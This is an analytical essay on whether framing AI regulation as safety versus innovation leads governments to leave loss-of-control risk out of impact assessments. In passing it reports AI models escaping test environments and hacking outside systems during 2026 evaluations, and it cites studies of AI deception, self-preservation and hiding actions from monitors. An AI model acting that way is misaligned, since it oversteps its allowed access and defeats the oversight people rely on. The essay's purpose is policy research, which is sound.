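# How the Safety-Versus-Innovation Framing Shapes Which AI Risks Regulators Measure

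## Background: how governments decide which AI risks to count

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the job as balancing safety against innovation. Before adopting a rule, many also write estimates of what it will cost and what harm it will prevent. Whether the idea of a balance affects those estimates is an open question. Officials who think regulation slows innovation may look for harms they can weigh against that loss, which in practice means harms that are already happening and can be counted. The risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system is hard to include in such a comparison, so officials may leave it out.

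Ministers rely on these documents when they choose between options, and opponents of a rule quote them. Including a harm is easier to defend when the document gives a figure for it than when it only describes it.

People often treat whether official documents give more space to present, countable harms and whether the safety-versus-innovation framing caused this as one question. Officials might leave out loss of control because they have no data on it or doubt that it is real, and then they would have left it out whatever language their ministers used.

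### The safety-versus-innovation framing

The safety-versus-innovation framing presents regulation as a trade-off between safety and innovation, where more of one means less of the other. The responsible minister used this framing in the foreword to the UK government's white paper (a formal statement of planned policy) *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), warning that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption". US Vice President JD Vance went further at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. In December 2026, the UK's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that tighter rules could make it harder for Britain to use leading AI systems from abroad, according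 to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

Official language is more mixed than these quotations suggest. The 2023 white paper also contains the opposite argument, that some safety helps innovation because people will not adopt AI unless the government deals with its risks. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, used both kinds of language within three weeks. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority". About a week later, the minister wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By 12 October, Narayan (2026) was calling public safety "non-negotiable" in *Building a Safer, More Secure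 Britain in the age of AI*.

Officials also differ on which harms count as safety risks. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights includes protection from discrimination and bias in its idea of safety, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a system could meet one standard and fail the other. Since then, some governments have moved towards "security". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and the institute announced that it would not focus on bias. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on "Innovation and Security". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*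 (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the order as an attempt to balance light regulation with security.

The safety-versus-innovation framing does not by itself determine which harms get official attention. Someone can accept it and still put the most extreme risk first. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, Michael Frank asked for a structure that "balances innovation and opportunity with risk" and advised lawmakers to start with the risk of human extinction.

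### What loss of control means, and how it differs from familiar harms

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot regain control in time to prevent serious harm. Published definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a UK-backed scientific review, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour, which could happen without anyone being hurt. Officials counting cases would get a different total from each definition.

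According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of human control over an AI system requires three conditions. The system must be able to undermine that control, for example by hiding what it does from monitors. It must have some tendency to do so. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, which is far greater for a system with access to cloud computing than for a customer service chatbot. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

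When officials speak of present AI risks, they usually mean discrimination, privacy breaches and fraud. Loss of control differs from these harms in four ways that matter to someone filling in an official form.

The first is past cases. Courts and regulators have dealt with privacy breaches for decades, and fines under the EU's data protection law have reached $1.3 billion, according to Kraus. Loss of control in the full sense has no such history, but there have been partial precedents since July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and broke into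 an outside organisation's systems. These episodes fall short of the stricter definitions of loss of control because people could still regain control.

The available data also differs between risks. Fraud victims report their losses to banks and the police, so a statistician can estimate a yearly rate and an average loss. The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from experiments. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 of these, covering eight properties that a dangerous system might have, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would carry over to real use. Their overall rating was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and for the most dangerous properties this may never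 improve much, because researchers cannot responsibly run a fully realistic test. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade does not cover newer ones.

The third difference is whether a risk has identifiable victims. A patient whose records leak can complain, sue or write to the government, although a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Nobody can say in advance whom a loss of control over AI would hurt. Wang notes that arguments about this risk treat humanity in general as the victim, and that other campaigners respond by asking whose safety is at stake.

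The last contrast, the time horizon, is less firm than it looks. Discrimination and fraud are already happening. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and called the timing of the risk unusually ambiguous. It also reported that the length of task AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can handle had doubled every seven months since 2019. It came out before the July incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually, in which case there may be no clear date when the risk stops being distant.

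### How a government makes a rule

Procedures vary between countries, and officials sometimes repeat or reorder the steps, but the general sequence is similar.

Officials start with a problem statement, a short account of what is going wrong and why the government should step in. In its 2023 statement, the UK government said that a patchwork of existing laws left companies unsure which rules applied to AI, and that this could weaken confidence and stifle innovation. Officials who define the problem this way will probably favour remedies that give companies certainty. The government could have started from a different problem, and Britain has still not settled which one to address. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree which risks its rules should cover.

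The government then holds a consultation, though sometimes this comes later. It publishes its proposals with a set of questions and invites companies, charities, academics and the public to reply by a deadline. The choice of questions influences the replies to some extent. For example, the 2023 white paper included a question on how far different kinds of regulatory "sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms try out new products, would support innovation. Respondents worried about loss of control could still raise it, but they would have to find a place for it in their reply.

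Officials then draw up options, which normally include doing nothing new. In 2023 the British options included leaving a set of principles as guidance and legally requiring regulators to have regard to them.

Before making a rule, the government compares the expected costs and benefits of these options in an official document called an impact assessment. Britain produced one for its 2023 proposals. Impact assessments usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a rule's costs and benefits in money where they can and compare the totals. Economists call an effect "monetised" if it has a money value and is included in the total. Non-monetised effects are only described in words or ranked from low to high.

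For a harm that may or may not happen, the basic calculation is

yearly benefit of the rule = yearly probability of the harm × size of the harm in money × share of the risk that the rule removes.

In an invented example, a system failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost £100 million, and a rule would halve that chance. The benefit is 0.01 × £100 million × 0.5, or £500,000 a year, and the rule is worth having if it costs less than that. If nobody is willing to state the 1%, officials can't calculate the benefit, and the harm moves to the non-monetised column however large it might be. The cost of complying with the rule usually stays in the total, because officials can estimate staff hours and wages. One way around this is break-even analysis, which calculates how large the missing benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost.

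A body outside the department that wrote the assessment may then review it. In the European Union this is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and in the United States it is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. Reviewers examine the quality of the analysis, but ministers or legislators make the decision. They can depart from the assessment's calculations and often have reasons to.

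Officials begin monitoring once the rule is in force. The UK government planned to track both the risks that AI poses across the economy and how far its new framework supported innovation. The figures that officials collect after one rule are often the only ones they have when they assess the next.

### Named, measured, priced, acted on

This process can be divided into four stages, and a risk can drop out partway through. Officials have *named* a risk when they mention it, *measured* it when they test for it or estimate it, *priced* it when they give it a money value, and *acted on* it when they impose a duty to address it.

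Suppose a parent tells the town council that a road crossing outside a school is dangerous. Once the clerk writes this in the minutes, the council has named the risk. It sends someone to count cars and look up injury records, and finds two injuries a year. If the council values preventing an injury at £60,000, the crossing does £120,000 of harm a year, while traffic lights would cost perhaps £40,000 a year. The council then orders the lights or decides that the money is needed elsewhere, in which case the risk drops out at the last stage even though it has been priced.

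The same town has an old dam upstream. The minutes mention it every year, but no engineer will estimate the chance that it fails, so the risk is named in the record and nothing more. The council might still close the valley road below the dam after one frightening winter, without any estimate. Because a risk can skip a stage, a missing price is weak evidence that a government has ignored it.

AI policy already has both kinds of gap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with its AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Yet when AI agents left their test environments in 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape during testing. The European Commission was nonetheless preparing formal probes in December,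 with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain has measurement without a duty. Its AI Security Institute tests agents for unauthorised actions, while Reynolds has rejected mandatory outside testing before release.

### Near-term is not the same as measurable

An AI risk can easily be near-term or measurable without being both, but discussions of AI policy tend to treat the two properties as one because fraud and privacy breaches have both.

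AI companions, applications that people use for emotionally engaging conversation, are a near-term concern, and some have tens of millions of users, but their effect on people's independence of judgement is hard to measure. The evidence on psychological effects is early and mixed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and researchers have little access to usage data and almost no long-term studies. By contrast, an asteroid collision large enough to threaten civilisation is very unlikely in any given century, but astronomers can find asteroids and calculate their paths. Frank put NASA's spending on this work at $150 million a year.

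When an official document leaves out loss of control, it is difficult to say why. The risk is hard to measure and its nearness is disputed, so officials may have thought it too far off or may have had no number to enter. AI companions offer a partial check because their effects are near but also hard to count. If impact assessments leave out those effects too, the difficulty of measurement is the likelier explanation. If assessments describe them at length and still omit loss of control, that difficulty cannot be the only reason. Neither result would be enough to show that the safety-versus-innovation framing caused the omission, since the framing could make officials prefer either near harms or countable ones.

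## The view that the framing steers regulators away from loss of control

Critics can hold this view without accusing anyone of bad faith. An official could privately believe that loss of control is the most serious danger in AI and still write an impact assessment that gives it no weight, because the assessment compares figures and nobody has a figure for that risk.

1. To balance safety against innovation, officials need both in comparable units, and the usual unit is money.
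2. The cost of complying with a rule comes in money and starts at once. The safety that the rule buys comes later, if at all, and has no price attached.
3. Officials can put a figure on a safety benefit only if the harm has happened often enough to give them a rate and an average loss.
4. A benefit without a figure weighs less in the decision than a benefit with one.
5. Officials therefore discount loss of control because they lack data on it, however important it may be.

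An invented example shows how leaving out loss of control could change a decision. Suppose a rule makes ten AI developers pay £2 million a year each for outside testing, and officials estimate that the testing will prevent £15 million of fraud a year. The rule's costs then exceed its benefits by £5 million a year. Now suppose the testing also cuts the risk of losing control by a tenth, and someone estimates that risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, with damage of £1 trillion. The extra benefit is 0.0001 × £1 trillion × 0.1, or £10 million a year, so the benefits now exceed the costs by £5 million. Officials may leave this benefit blank because they don't know its size, but the total is the same as if they had entered zero. Including an estimate would not always change the result. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, the extra benefit would be £1 million and the costs would still exceed the benefits.

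### Balancing without a common unit

Cost-benefit analysis needs a common unit, but balancing does not always require one. A judge can balance a newspaper's freedom against a family's privacy without pricing either, and a minister who talks of balancing safety and innovation may mean only this kind of balancing. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article on AI's large-scale risks, Kolt (2024) describes cost-benefit analysis as the more formal version, with health, welfare and safety on one side and growth, innovation and competitiveness on the other.

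The demand for figures therefore comes from cost-benefit analysis itself, and would probably continue even if ministers talked about AI differently. Livermore (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that US agencies have used the method for decades in areas such as car safety and air quality. This weakens the argument if it blames the framing rather than the method. A defender could reply that the framing gives the method its authority in AI policy. A government that saw AI rules mainly as protection against disaster might set a safety standard first and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. This reply is plausible, but it is an inference.

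The claim about costs and benefits is partly documented. Analysts can usually express compliance costs in money, but they can do the same for some safety benefits. For example, they routinely put a money value on the deaths that a car safety rule prevents. The difference between costs and benefits is therefore smaller than proponents of this view claim.

Lost innovation is a bigger difficulty for the argument, because nobody can count the products that companies would have built under a looser rule. Kolt expects the largest costs and benefits of AI regulation to be impossible to quantify in advance. If officials gave less weight to effects without a figure, they should discount lost innovation as much as loss of control, yet ministers talk about lost innovation constantly. One likely reason is that companies can tell officials, in consultations and elsewhere, what a rule would stop them from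 doing. Officials can apparently still give weight to an effect without a figure if somebody with influence argues that it matters.

### Harms with no history

Kolt writes about algorithmic black swans, a name taken from Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. The category is wider than loss of control and includes accidents with general-purpose systems, criminal misuse and the slow erosion of democratic institutions. Kolt argues that American and European proposals mostly addressed immediate risks and either ignored these larger ones or dealt with them badly. Under one draft of the EU's AI Act, for instance, the developer of a general-purpose system could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions.

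Kolt gives several reasons for the neglect. People, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare and severe events, and conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. The second reason is close to the third and fourth steps of the argument. But Kolt's evidence about AI comes from the content of the proposals, which cannot show why officials wrote them that way. Kolt leaves open whether the proposals' weak treatment of general-purpose systems was due to carelessness, lobbying or a different view of the risk.

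Kolt also points to legal tradition, an explanation unrelated to figures or innovation. The AI Act builds on product safety law, which protects individual consumers. Canada's draft law defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss. Officials working from such a definition have no obvious way to account for harm to a society as a whole, even if they have excellent data on it.

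Officials can estimate the cost of some harms that have little or no history. Livermore describes the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the present and future damage from greenhouse gas emissions. The Obama and Biden administrations counted damage worldwide, while the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, but all three could produce an estimate because economists had models linking emissions to later losses. The third step should therefore be that officials need either past cases or an accepted model of how the harm comes about.

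Loss of control still fails that test. No agreed model connects a system's behaviour in a laboratory to a yearly probability of disaster, and the experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed do not supply one. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, points out more generally that for some AI technologies regulators cannot calculate either the probability or the size of a bad outcome, a condition of deep uncertainty. With that amendment, the third step is the best supported of the five.

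Kolt nevertheless does not ask governments to stop weighing safety against innovation, but accepts that regulation could discourage innovation and proposes that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to worst-case outcomes. If that is workable, officials could keep the safety-versus-innovation framing and still rank loss of control among the most important risks.

### Whether a missing figure costs a risk its place

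If the fourth step is right, officials will pay less attention to risks they cannot count. The largest relevant data set comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It covers 684 US federal documents on AI dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coded each document for 24 risks. Coverage of a risk was "good" if the document described specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more, and "minimal" if the document only mentioned it briefly.

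| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage | Share of those that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
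| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |

Federal documents only partly support the view that officials favour present, countable harms. In line with that view, they mention privacy almost five times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control. But governance failure and competitive dynamics (rival developers racing and releasing unsafe systems) each appear in more than a third of the documents, though neither has an obvious price. Environmental harm is mentioned as rarely as AI pursuing its own goals, although electricity meters can measure part of it. And the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals describe specific measures about as often as those that mention privacy.

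Hung and colleagues instead suggest that officials cover privacy and security because established regulatory categories give them a template to follow. Coverage is thinner for harms that are complex or indirect, or that nobody is clearly responsible for. The two explanations overlap because familiar categories often come with data, but only the template explanation accounts for why officials neglect a harm they could measure.

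The count of 38 for loss of control is probably too low, because the separate category of dangerous capabilities includes AI systems that spread copies of themselves. The researchers also gave a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. Because Congress can pass a law without a cost-benefit analysis, the collection is an indirect test of what happens inside such an analysis. The collection ends six months before the incidents of July 2026.

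Legislators have acted on loss of control without putting a price on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) records that California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report. The law and the EU's Code of Practice partly close the gap that Kolt found in the earlier drafts. The law also rules out the extreme version of the fourth step, that a risk with no figure gets no action. The milder version, that such a risk gets less weight than it otherwise would, is still an inference, since testing it would require comparing similar decisions made with and without a figure.

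The conclusion that officials discount loss of control because they lack data, rather than because they think it unimportant, depends on what they would do if they had the data. Some might still doubt the risk. A lack of strong evidence can be a reason to doubt the risk as well as an obstacle to measuring it. Uuk and colleagues argue that better measurement would guard against both overreaction and inaction.

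They also report a difference between two government bodies that is hard to explain by data alone. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both can read the same research, and the US center prioritized AI-assisted biological attacks even though there is no long record of such attacks from which to estimate a yearly rate. The choice of mandate seems to matter at least as much as the number of past cases.

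### Dangers that never reach an assessment

All five steps start with officials who are already assessing a rule. According to Livermore, the main trouble with catastrophic risks in the United States comes earlier, when agencies choose what to regulate. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has very little influence over that choice. It can review a rule and suggest changes only after an agency has chosen to work on it. If no agency proposes a rule on some danger, the office has nothing to review, and nobody calculates the cost of inaction.

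Courts seldom fill this gap. Federal law lets judges compel an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but Livermore says plaintiffs have so much to prove that the provision has almost no effect. Outsiders can also petition an agency for a rule, but if it refuses, judges usually defer to its decision.

Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to pass over catastrophes. The first is legal. In 2022 it was hard even to identify which agency would be responsible for advanced AI. The second is political, since most of the people at risk cannot vote because they live abroad or have not been born. Short presidential terms make this worse. In Livermore's example, an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of one in a million has about a 5% chance of happening over 50,000 years (1 − 0.999999^50,000 ≈ 0.049), but only about a four in a million chance over a four-year term.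 The third reason is psychological, and the evidence for it is mixed. People often ignore very small probabilities, but they also overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread, and films have made some catastrophes very vivid.

The White House has occasionally pushed agencies to start work. Under George W. Bush, the review office sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular actions. One letter urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Livermore proposes doing this regularly for catastrophes, with the office leading a search across government for worthwhile measures that no agency has taken up.

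This account is an alternative to the five-step argument. Livermore thinks many measures against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, would pass a cost-benefit test with the methods agencies already use. If that is right, leaving a line blank in an assessment is a smaller problem than not writing one at all, and more cost-benefit analysis would help.

The framing could still have an effect at this earlier stage. Agencies set their agendas partly to please presidents, members of Congress and interest groups, and a president who thinks safety rules slow innovation can discourage an agency from proposing any. But such a president would presumably discourage rules on discrimination and privacy too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an extreme case, the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win an AI race. According to Abiri, people who believe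 this accept safety, privacy and misuse hazards alike in exchange for a lead. That would explain why regulation is weak generally, but not why officials measure some risks and leave out others.

### Whether regulation really costs innovation

The framing also rests on the factual claim that stricter rules reduce innovation. If the claim is wrong, officials are weighing safety against a loss of innovation that is smaller than they think or does not exist. Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that the usual evidence for this claim is poor.

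That evidence is the gap between the United States and Europe. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms and American companies for 73%, according to figures Bradford cites. American companies also invest six times as much in AI. Because Europe has much stricter digital rules, many commentators conclude that the rules caused the gap. Vance drew that conclusion in Paris, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts.

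Bradford points to four other differences. Europe's digital market is still fragmented, so new companies have trouble growing across the continent. Its capital markets are less developed, which leaves young companies short of money to expand. Harsh bankruptcy laws deter founders from taking risks. Europe has also done less than the United States to attract skilled immigrants. Bradford argues that these differences explain most of the gap and that governments can have both ambitious regulation and a strong technology industry.

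The best objection is that regulation could still have an effect alongside the other causes. The two economies differ in at least five relevant ways, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Research on individual companies is better suited to that. Bradford's first footnote cites a 2021 paper by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, which found that companies hesitate to invest when hiring more people would bring them under closer regulation. A rule might therefore reduce innovation somewhat even if it does not explain why Europe has no Google. Bradford's article is also mainly about privacy, competition and online content, and the effect of making a few AI developers test for loss of control is a separate question.

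So Bradford weakens the claim that the trade-off is large and inevitable but does not rule out a trade-off. Bradford argues that belief in the trade-off, lobbying, and deadlock in Congress have made American lawmakers reluctant to regulate technology companies. This claim is about how much officials regulate, not which risks they choose.

Another supposed choice, between present and future harms, may matter more for loss of control. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the same measures often address both. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can reveal both toxic output and how the system acts in unfamiliar situations. A government that requires red teaming because of present harms would then gain some protection against loss of control, even if its impact assessment omits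 that risk. The amount of protection would depend on what the testers look for.

### Direct tests on officials

The closest thing to a direct test is a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. Each message presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

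Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Whether the framing was competition or ethics made no difference. The researchers' own summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes this as surprising, given how much policy discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the framing view, in which economic language crowds out concern about harm. It does not test whether the framing steers regulators away from loss of control, because none of the reported messages concerned that risk. The ethics story was about a present harm, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Clicks also show only interest, and an official can be interested in a risk without giving it any weight in a decision.

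A second study, Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), analyzed the text of 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. The innovation frame appeared in 417 of them, the ethics frame in 413 and the competition frame in 187. Among 4.9 million tweets from the public, innovation was almost four times as common as ethics. Public attention to AI in general, and to AI as a source of innovation, predicted later attention in Congress, while public attention to its ethics did not. This is some evidence that politicians respond more readily to economic talk. But Schiff warns that the method provides little evidence about cause, and the tweets predate most of the political debate about AI safety.

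Surveys of officials are scarce too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. The earlier study surveyed 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. Such surveys record officials' opinions, which may have little to do with how a minister described the problem to them.

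No known experiment has randomly varied the safety-versus-innovation framing and measured how officials then ranked loss of control against other risks. Hung and colleagues did not code their 684 documents for the framing, so their data cannot show whether documents that use it mention fewer long-term risks. Researchers could test the framing's effect by giving officials identical evidence about loss of control, discrimination and fraud, and asking them to divide a fixed testing budget. They would describe the task to half the officials as balancing safety against innovation and to the rest as preventing serious harm. If officials given the safety-versus-innovation framing gave loss of control a smaller share, a lack of data could not explain the difference, because both groups would have had the same evidence.

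## The view that the focus on near-term harms is justified or has other causes

People who doubt that the safety-versus-innovation framing steers regulators away from loss of control tend to make one of two claims. Some think regulators are right to deal with documented harms before speculative ones. Others think regulators neglect loss of control for reasons unrelated to how ministers talk about innovation, such as a lack of staff. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a regulator with no staff who can test an AI system has a good excuse for not testing it, but the public may still be worse off.

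### The case for dealing with documented harms first

Fraud and leaks of private data are hurting people now. Regulators who act on these harms can also find out whether the action worked, for instance by comparing fraud losses before and after a rule takes effect. They can't test a rule meant to prevent loss of control of AI in this way, because if no disaster follows, the rule may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent.

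The economist James Broughel makes this case in *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation. Broughel lists eleven kinds of nearer risk, from data security and discrimination to weapons and lost jobs, and puts existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) last. Broughel mainly objects to hasty rules, and borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem or know that it exists. The examples include proposals for a federal AI agency, licensing of advanced AI products and an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Broughel argues that supporters of such ideas often fail to explain what problem they would solve or how, and that a bad rule could delay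 large benefits in areas such as healthcare and education.

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel calls for evaluating existential risk carefully, giving it priority if the danger proves large enough, and possibly adopting "more aggressive solutions" than nearer risks need. Broughel also wants to balance liberty, innovation and necessary regulation, and is thus another writer who uses the language of balance while leaving room for the most extreme risk. But Broughel wants evidence of the danger before officials give it priority, and this standard of proof poses a difficulty because most of the evidence on loss of control comes from experiments in artificial settings.

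The evidence on present harms is also weaker than this argument suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. A regulator who put documented harms first would still have to act on some of them without good figures.

### Whether compliance costs can kill people

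Broughel also argues that regulation itself causes deaths, because employees, customers or shareholders have to pay for compliance, and people with less money spend less on things that protect them, such as home security or a healthier way of life. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* applies this argument to draft White House requirements for federal agencies that use AI. It estimates that one person dies for about every $75 million of lost income, a figure Broughel calls the "value of an induced death". This differs from the value of a statistical life, which is what a government would spend to prevent one death.

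The basic test compares that threshold with a rule's cost for each life it saves:

$500 million ÷ 10 lives = $50 million a life.

Because $50 million is below $75 million, the rule passes. The lost income causes about 6.7 deaths (500 ÷ 75), so the rule saves about 3.3 lives on net. If the rule saved only five people, it would cost $100 million per life and cause more deaths than it prevented.

A longer example adds time. A rule costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives in five years. The cost causes about 13 deaths at first, so the rule looks worthwhile once the 50 lives are saved. But Broughel assumes that $750 million of the money would otherwise have gone into investments earning 7% a year, so the loss keeps growing, while the value of an induced death grows by only 2% a year. The article concludes that the deaths overtake the 50 lives after about ten years, without giving a formula. On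 the most direct reading of its figures, the number of deaths after *t* years is

3.3 + 10 × (1.07 ÷ 1.02)^*t*,

where 3.3 is the number of deaths from the $250 million that people would have spent rather than invested. That gives about 19 deaths after ten years and 50 only after about 32 years.

More fundamentally, any rule that saves lives only once will eventually fail the method's test, however many people it saves, as long as investments grow faster than the value of an induced death. The example also omits what the 50 survivors would earn and invest. Broughel acknowledges that estimates of the $75 million figure vary. If the true value were twice as high, the rule would cause half as many deaths.

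Even if the method is sound, it should also count deaths in a catastrophe. Broughel says that many AI rules never save any lives because that is not their purpose. This is fair for a rule about, say, explaining why software refused someone a loan, but preventing deaths is a large part of the reason for regulating loss of control. Suppose a $500 million rule addresses a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI causes a disaster killing 10 million people, and reduces that chance by a hundredth. The expected number of lives saved is

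0.0001 × 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The cost is again $50 million a life, so the rule passes. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the rule would save one expected life for $500 million and would fail. The rule passes in this invented example only if the chance is above about 1 in 15,000. Counting deaths from compliance costs therefore does not settle whether near-term harms should come first, because the answer depends on a probability nobody can state with confidence.

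### Preparing for harm without predicting it

Other researchers expect AI to transform society but doubt that the whole response should depend on controlling the technology itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the inertia of large organisations. They say that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI development. At the other extreme, people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit the use of AI. Kapoor and his colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

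They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, the most neglected. It includes stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. This approach is attractive to officials who cannot estimate the probability of losing control of AI. A better-protected power grid is useful against criminals as well as against an uncontrolled AI system, so the spending may be worthwhile even if no such system ever appears.

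Kapoor and colleagues also point out that caution causes harm in the present. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If the cars are safer, delaying them causes deaths that officials could estimate from accident records.

Resilience is less adequate where people could not regain control, because preparation would have to stop the damage before that point. Much also depends on whether bottlenecks give people enough time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is like a separate species. In the newer article, they and Bommasani report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, although agents have improved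 rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify. This finding is relevant to how soon AI could take over AI research, but less relevant to containment, since a system does not need to write good papers to break out of a test environment.

### Critics who think extinction gets too much attention

Some critics of AI companies also want less discussion of extinction. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that media predictions of catastrophe rely on science fiction and do not point towards realistic changes in policy. But the same essay says that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containment. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, by Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026), likewise rejects the story of rogue AI but accepts that the systems pose risks. Broughel cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature*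 that called for less talk of a future doomsday and more attention to the risks AI poses today.

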